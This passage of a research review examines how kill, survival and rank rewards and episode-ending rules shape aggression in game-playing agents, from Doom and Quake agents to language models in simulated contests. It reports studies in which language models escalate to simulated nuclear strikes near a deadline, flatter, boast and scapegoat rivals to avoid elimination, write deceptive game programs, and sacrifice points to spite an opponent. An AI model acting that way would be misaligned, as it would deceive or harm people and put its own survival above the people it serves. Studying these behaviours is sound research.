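A team that is sure to finish between ninth and sixteenth can gain points only from kills, so it should attack whenever it can, even if it drops several places. A team in the final two has reason to be cautious, because pursuing a single kill is worthwhile only if it lowers the team's chance of winning by less than one eighth, or one quarter if each kill is worth a full point.

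Kills could provide most of the points, even though a single kill is worth little compared with first place, because so many kills are available. With 16 teams of eight, at least 120 agents have to die before only one team remains. If other teams killed all 120, kills would earn 60 points in total, compared with 32 for placement. The kill total can vary, because a death caused by the fog or a scripted character earns nobody a kill.

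### Letting wins choose the weights

A designer can let training adjust the value of a kill instead of fixing it in advance. Jaderberg and colleagues did this at DeepMind with agents that played capture the flag in the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Teams score by bringing the other team's flag to their own base. A player who hits an opponent enough times sends that opponent back to its starting point, which can stop an attack or free a stolen flag.

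Each agent in the population learned to maximise its own internal rewards for game events, such as picking up a flag or hitting an opponent. Meanwhile, the training process compared the agents by how often they won, copied the more successful ones and slightly altered their rewards. Petrenko and colleagues later did much the same with their Doom agents.

Eliminating an opponent can thus be a terminal goal for an individual agent, whose internal reward counts eliminations directly, but it is instrumental for the selection process, because a high reward for eliminations spreads only if the agents that have it tend to win. The reward weights can also change during training. A large reward for hitting opponents may help beginners learn to aim, but selection may then reduce it once chasing opponents keeps skilled agents away from the flag.

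Selecting agents by wins corrects poorly weighted rewards only imperfectly. It compares whole agents, so an agent rewarded too much for eliminations can still spread through the population if it aims or moves better than the rest. Because the agents mostly play one another, a reward that works against this population may also work badly against opponents who play differently.

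## What do experiments show when the reward is varied within one game?

Most of the agents described so far differed in more than their rewards. Arnold crouched and IntelAct did not, and the second Neural MMO contest changed its weapons and map along with its scoring. To isolate a reward's effect, an experimenter has to keep the game fixed and change only the reward. Few experiments do this in games where players can kill, and the two most useful ones are small.

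### One Doom agent, five goals

*Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) describes a Doom agent that takes its goal as an input. Its network receives the screen image, the agent's ammunition, health and kill count, and three weights that set how much each of those numbers matters. For each possible action, the network predicts how the numbers will change up to 32 steps ahead. The agent takes the action whose predicted changes have the highest weighted total. An agent of this type, IntelAct, won Track 2 of the 2016 contest.

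With this design, an experimenter can give the same trained network a new goal without retraining it. Comparisons between agents with different goals are therefore unusually clean, because the agents have had identical experience.

The test took place in a maze with scattered health kits and ammunition, where monsters keep appearing and shoot fireballs at the agent. An episode lasts one minute, or until the agent dies. The main goal combined ammunition, health and kills, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Dosovitskiy and Koltun divided ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30 before applying the weights, so one kill counted as much as 15 rounds of ammunition or 60 points of health.

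They trained three versions of the agent. The first always had the mixed goal. The second had random weights between 0 and 1 in each episode. The third had random weights between −1 and 1, so it sometimes had to avoid kills or waste ammunition. The table gives the average number of kills per episode, with the agent's final health in brackets.

| Goal at test time | Weights (ammunition, health, kills) | Trained on the mixed goal | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
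|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 33.6 (97) | 31.5 (97) | 28.9 (94) |
| Kills only | 0, 0, 1 | 11.5 (−4) | 20.6 (30) | 24.6 (71) |
| Health only | 0, 1, 0 | 2.6 (3) | 6.6 (78) | 7.9 (70) |
| "Pacifist" | 1, 1, −1 | 0.0 (−2) | 0.2 (4) | 0.0 (84) |
| Waste ammunition | −1, 0, 0 | 1.7 (−8) | 1.2 (−8) | 1.7 (−9) |

The goal made a large difference to the number of kills. The third version killed about 29 monsters a minute with the mixed goal and none with the pacifist one. The goal that counted only kills didn't produce the most kills under any of the training methods.

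#### Why aiming only at kills produced fewer kills

No policy gets more kills than the best possible policy for getting kills. So if an agent rewarded only for kills gets fewer than an agent with a mixed reward, it has not learned the best policy for its own reward.

One reason is that the agent predicts only 32 steps ahead, which is 3.66 seconds, or about a sixteenth of an episode. A health kit may keep it alive for another ten kills, but any kills after those 3.66 seconds add nothing to the predicted total. With the mixed goal, the agent picks up the kit because health itself counts. The weights on health and ammunition thus stand in for kills beyond the agent's horizon, much as shaping rewards do.

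The final measurements fit this explanation. The version trained on the mixed goal ended its kills-only episodes with an average of 0.3 rounds of ammunition and slightly negative health, so it had usually run out of ammunition and died before the minute was up. When given the mixed goal, it finished with 83 rounds and nearly full health.

Unfamiliarity with the goal also explains part of the gap. The first version had never been given a goal of kills alone, and it got two thirds fewer kills when switched to that goal. The drop was about a third for the second version and only 15% for the third. The third comparison is the fairest, though even there the agent got more kills when its goal included other things.

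Another experiment in the paper shows a similar effect in training. In a version of the maze with varied wall textures, an agent that learned to predict all three measurements made 22.6 kills per episode, compared with 10.3 for one that learned to predict only kills. The second agent had less to learn from and also couldn't give any weight to health or ammunition, so either could explain the gap.

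In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) gave the third version of the agent a small network that adjusts the weights during play. They evolved this network over 100 generations, keeping the variants that scored best. In the original maze, where the score was the number of kills, the adjustable weights did no better than the fixed mixture. The agent killed monsters so quickly that it took little damage, so collecting supplies barely interfered with fighting.

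The next experiment used a harder version of the maze, in which monsters had twice the health, the agent started with 10% health and no ammunition, and the agent lost 100 points for dying. The evolved weights shifted from kills towards health, and the agent scored significantly better with them than with the fixed mixture. The best network gave less weight to kills when ammunition was low and more once the agent had collected some. This shows that the best weight on kills depends on the surroundings, even for an agent whose skills stay the same. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the death penalty from that of the tougher monsters, since both changed at once.

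The learning method can matter as much as the goal. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained two standard reinforcement-learning methods on the same mixture of rewards in the same maze. One averaged 1.2 kills per episode and the other 5.6, while their own agent averaged 33.5. Someone who saw only the kill counts might have wrongly concluded that the first agent wasn't rewarded for kills.

#### Were the health-only kills defensive?

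With the health-only goal, the second and third versions still killed seven or eight monsters a minute. These kills may have been a way to protect the agent's health, since dead monsters shoot no fireballs, or a side effect of firing at random, since the goal gave no weight to ammunition.

The agent told to waste ammunition gives a rough baseline for random fire. According to Ellefsen and Torresen, the agent starts with 20 rounds. Under this goal, the third version used about 19 and killed 1.7 monsters, or one per 11 rounds. At that rate, the 7.9 kills under the health-only goal would have taken almost 90 rounds. The agent could have picked up that many, but it seems more likely that it aimed some of its shots.

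But the killing wasn't necessary for staying healthy. The third version killed nobody under the pacifist goal and finished with more health (84) than under the health-only goal (70). The pacifist goal also rewards collecting ammunition, which may have helped by keeping the agent moving. Ellefsen and Torresen suggest this explanation for a similar result in a maze with no ammunition, where their best agent still gave ammunition a positive weight.

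Two further tests could have settled the matter. One would set the weights to 1, 1 and 0 to check whether the agent still kills when shooting uses up ammunition it values but killing carries no penalty. The other would remove the monsters' fireballs to check whether the agent still shoots when it has nothing to defend against.

Under the pacifist goal, only the third version combined no kills with good health, and it was the only one that had trained with negative weights. The first version also killed nobody, but it ended with health below zero, so this was probably due more to dying early than to avoiding kills.

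The opponents in all these tests were monsters, which attack no matter what the agent does. They don't learn, so they can't keep a truce or retaliate more fiercely against an aggressive agent. None of the five goals depended on rank. The experiment shows how one agent's goal affects its killing, but not how rivals with the same goal would affect one another.

### When a kill ends the episode

In Fanti's arena, agents compete against rivals that are also learning. The agents are discs in a walled room, each with a short-range weapon, and they can pick up items that restore health. The safe zone shrinks until it disappears, so no agent can survive indefinitely. With two agents in the arena, Fanti tested three settings, which he called low, medium and high competitiveness.

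| Setting | Each step alive | Each step dead | Each kill | Moment of death | The episode ends when | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both are dead | Almost always attacked an opponent within range |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | One is left | Stopped attacking each other |
| High | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | One is left | Played erratically, with kills near zero |

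In the low setting, the number of kills rose early in training and then levelled off below one per episode. In the medium setting with the same items, it fell nearly to zero by the end. These agents still knew how to attack, since they kept swinging their weapons when nobody was near, but they nearly stopped when the opponent came within reach. In a second version of the medium setting, which added breakable boxes to the room, the agents used their weapons only on the boxes.

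With two agents, the medium setting's ending rule discourages fighting, although the settings' names suggest that it should produce more fighting than the low one. This is because the first kill also stops the killer's own reward. In the low setting, the killer keeps collecting 1 per step and no longer has a rival who might attack it or take the healing items.

The medium setting gives the two agents almost the same interests. Both receive a reward for every step until the first death, which ends the episode. Fanti notes that their returns differ by only 1. Each agent's return is therefore roughly the length of the episode, so each does best by keeping the other alive. This setting is close to the survival duel that stops at the first death, in which neither player ever has a reason to shoot.

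Fanti changed the ending rule and the reward for being dead at the same time, so either could have caused the difference. But an agent can hardly receive the penalty for being dead if the episode ends when it dies. With two agents, comparing low with medium therefore nearly isolates the effect of the ending rule.

#### Why a bonus of 100 wasn't enough

The high setting adds 100 for a kill and subtracts 100 for dying. Kills rose slowly during training but stayed close to zero. Some episodes ended with an early kill. In others, the agents never met, and both survived until the zone forced them out. In the rest, an agent died because it failed to follow the zone. The agents used fewer healing items than in the other settings.

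Fanti's explanation is that the bonus was too small. Since a kill still ends the episode, an agent may earn more by surviving than by killing early. Suppose that both agents would otherwise live for another L steps. A certain kill then brings the bonus b and forfeits the pay for those steps, so it is worthwhile if

b > 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴸ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

Without discounting, the right-hand side is L, so a bonus of 100 is too small whenever the agents could expect more than 100 further steps. But Fanti trained the agents with γ = 0.99, which makes 100 further steps worth 63, 300 steps worth 95, and any number of steps worth at most 100. By this calculation, which isn't in Fanti's paper, a certain kill should have been at least as good as any future without one.

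A fight is seldom certain, though. If the two agents are equally likely to win, fighting at once is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

An agent that delays the same fight by 100 steps earns 63 in reward while it waits and loses nothing. Under these rewards, it is better to delay any fight that carries some risk of death, provided the rival waits too and the odds don't get worse. Even a certain kill is worth no more now than later. The agents therefore had good reason to avoid each other early on, but not to keep doing so until the zone disappeared.

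Well-trained agents might have learned to fight just before the end. These agents had little practice at it, and they still overshot items and wandered out of the zone. So the ending rule explains why they didn't hurry to kill, but the lack of late fights may be due more to poor skill.

The high setting and the medium setting with boxes have the same ending rule and items, so they differ only in the rewards for killing and dying. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the kill bonus, because the penalty for dying makes fights less attractive. Fanti didn't try a kill bonus in episodes that run until everyone is dead. In those episodes, a kill wouldn't reduce the killer's future reward, so even a small bonus should encourage attacks. In the survival duel, the threat of retaliation could outweigh a small bonus, but that threat doesn't arise with Fanti's networks, which have no memory of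 who attacked first.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation (2025)* describes a game in which a direct reward did increase fighting. Tribes of simulated creatures carry bricks and defend towers. At first the winner of a fight got no reward, although the loser was stunned and dropped any brick it was carrying. Too few creatures fought for any of them to specialise in attack or defence. Giving the winner a reward of 1 increased fighting, as the designer wanted. The winner of a fight in this game can still earn more rewards, which may be why a reward of 1 worked there and a reward of 100 did so little in Fanti's arena.

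#### Teams, and the limits of the experiment

The ending rule should restrain agents less when there are more than two players, because only the last kill ends the episode. Fanti also ran the three settings with two teams of two. In the medium setting, these agents did not become peaceful. They seldom looked for opponents but almost always attacked those within range. This fits the prediction, although the shared team reward also changed the incentives.

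In the low and medium settings, the teams' returns also rose for about 4 million steps and then fell, as agents spread out across the room and sometimes ignored the safe zone. Fanti suspects they had learned that standing near others was dangerous. An attack does far more damage in a short time than the zone, so keeping away from other agents can be more urgent than staying inside. The agents in the two-agent medium setting had no such reason to scatter, because nobody attacked.

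These findings come from a small experiment. Training lasted 10 million steps per setting, which Fanti describes as much less than in related work. Fanti counted kills and items, but described who attacked whom, and when, from watching episodes. The agents also shared one set of network weights, so each always faced an opponent with the same learned habits, and a peaceful agent never had to deal with an aggressive one.

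### Changing the deadline for language models

An episode can also end because time runs out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Nine crises had no stated deadline, though play stopped after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had a deadline, after which the balance between the two sides decided the winner.

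The deadline seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to a third, although its median peak score stayed at about 850.

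The effect resembles the breakdown of the truce in a duel with a known last turn. A player who is behind gains nothing by waiting if the deadline will make its loss final. Two of the games ended exactly at the deadline with a nuclear strike that settled the result. GPT-5.2, however, had chosen a lesser action in both of its all-out wars, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum.

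Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios and weren't varied separately. A crisis about the survival of a regime may produce more escalation than one about an alliance, with or without a deadline. With so few games per model, the size of the change is more convincing than the explanation for it. The simulation also had no separate rewards for destroying the other side and for surviving, so its results are evidence about the ending rule, not about the choice between kill, rank and survival rewards.

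### Changing the goal in the prompt

An experimenter can change a language model's objective by rewriting a few lines of the prompt. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of models debate the same questions with and without a threat of elimination. In the competitive prompt, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform".

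Another model rated each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The table shows the resulting "over-competition" score alongside answer quality for groups of four. Quality means accuracy on the factual questions and the factual reliability of the claims in the other two tasks.

| Task | Score without the threat | Score with the threat | Score with the threat and a fair judge | Quality without the threat | Quality with the threat |
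|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The threat raised the score on every task, and raised it much more on tasks with no clearly right answer. A fair judge, who commented on the quality of the answers after each round, reduced the score but also lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

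Boasting increased most, and personal attacks increased less. This fits the argument that sabotage brings little benefit in contests with several players. But language models may also be better at boasting than at insulting, or less inclined to avoid it. The experiment had no two-player version, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

In one variant, the models voted on whose proposal was worst. As the rounds passed and the group eliminated members, their votes contained more aggression and more scapegoating, in which a model disparaged an opponent to protect itself. This comes closest to models attacking one another to avoid elimination. But the competitive prompt combines a single winner, a zero-sum contest and removal of the loser, so the results can't show whether the models were responding to rank or to survival.

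In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) separated objectives more carefully, using games without elimination. Copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game in which a player loses points when the other takes their coins. The payoffs stayed the same, but the prompt set one of three objectives: the highest score, the highest score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or the highest score with deception where it helped.

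The programs written to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, while those written to play fairly relied mostly on countermeasures and on imitating the opponent. Yet the deceptive programs didn't score substantially more than their opponents. Each pairing played ten separate runs of ten programming rounds, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons of stated goals.

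A language model may also respond to features of a score that shouldn't matter, or pursue a goal nobody gave it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages (2026)* multiplies every penalty in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play as before. As the title indicates, the models' cooperation still varied with the scale. *neuralFOMO (2025)* reports that Qwen-3-30B, in an experiment on dividing points, gave up four of its own points to lower an opponent's score, as if it were rewarded for its score relative to the opponent's.

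These results make it harder to interpret a simple comparison between a prompt that offers points for kills and one that offers points for survival. If attacks increased, the cause could be the incentive, the size of the numbers or the word "kill". For example, in Masumori and Ikegami's starvation test, GPT-4o attacked far less when the prompt included a single sentence about a game, although the consequences of attacking stayed the same. A good experiment would therefore also vary the wording and the size of the numbers while keeping the incentives fixed.

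No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same agents in one elimination game under kill, survival and rank rewards in turn. ROAR, the shooting game for multimodal models, would suit such an experiment because its code is public and researchers can edit its levels. So far, Wang and colleagues have scored all the models in its last-survivor level with one formula.
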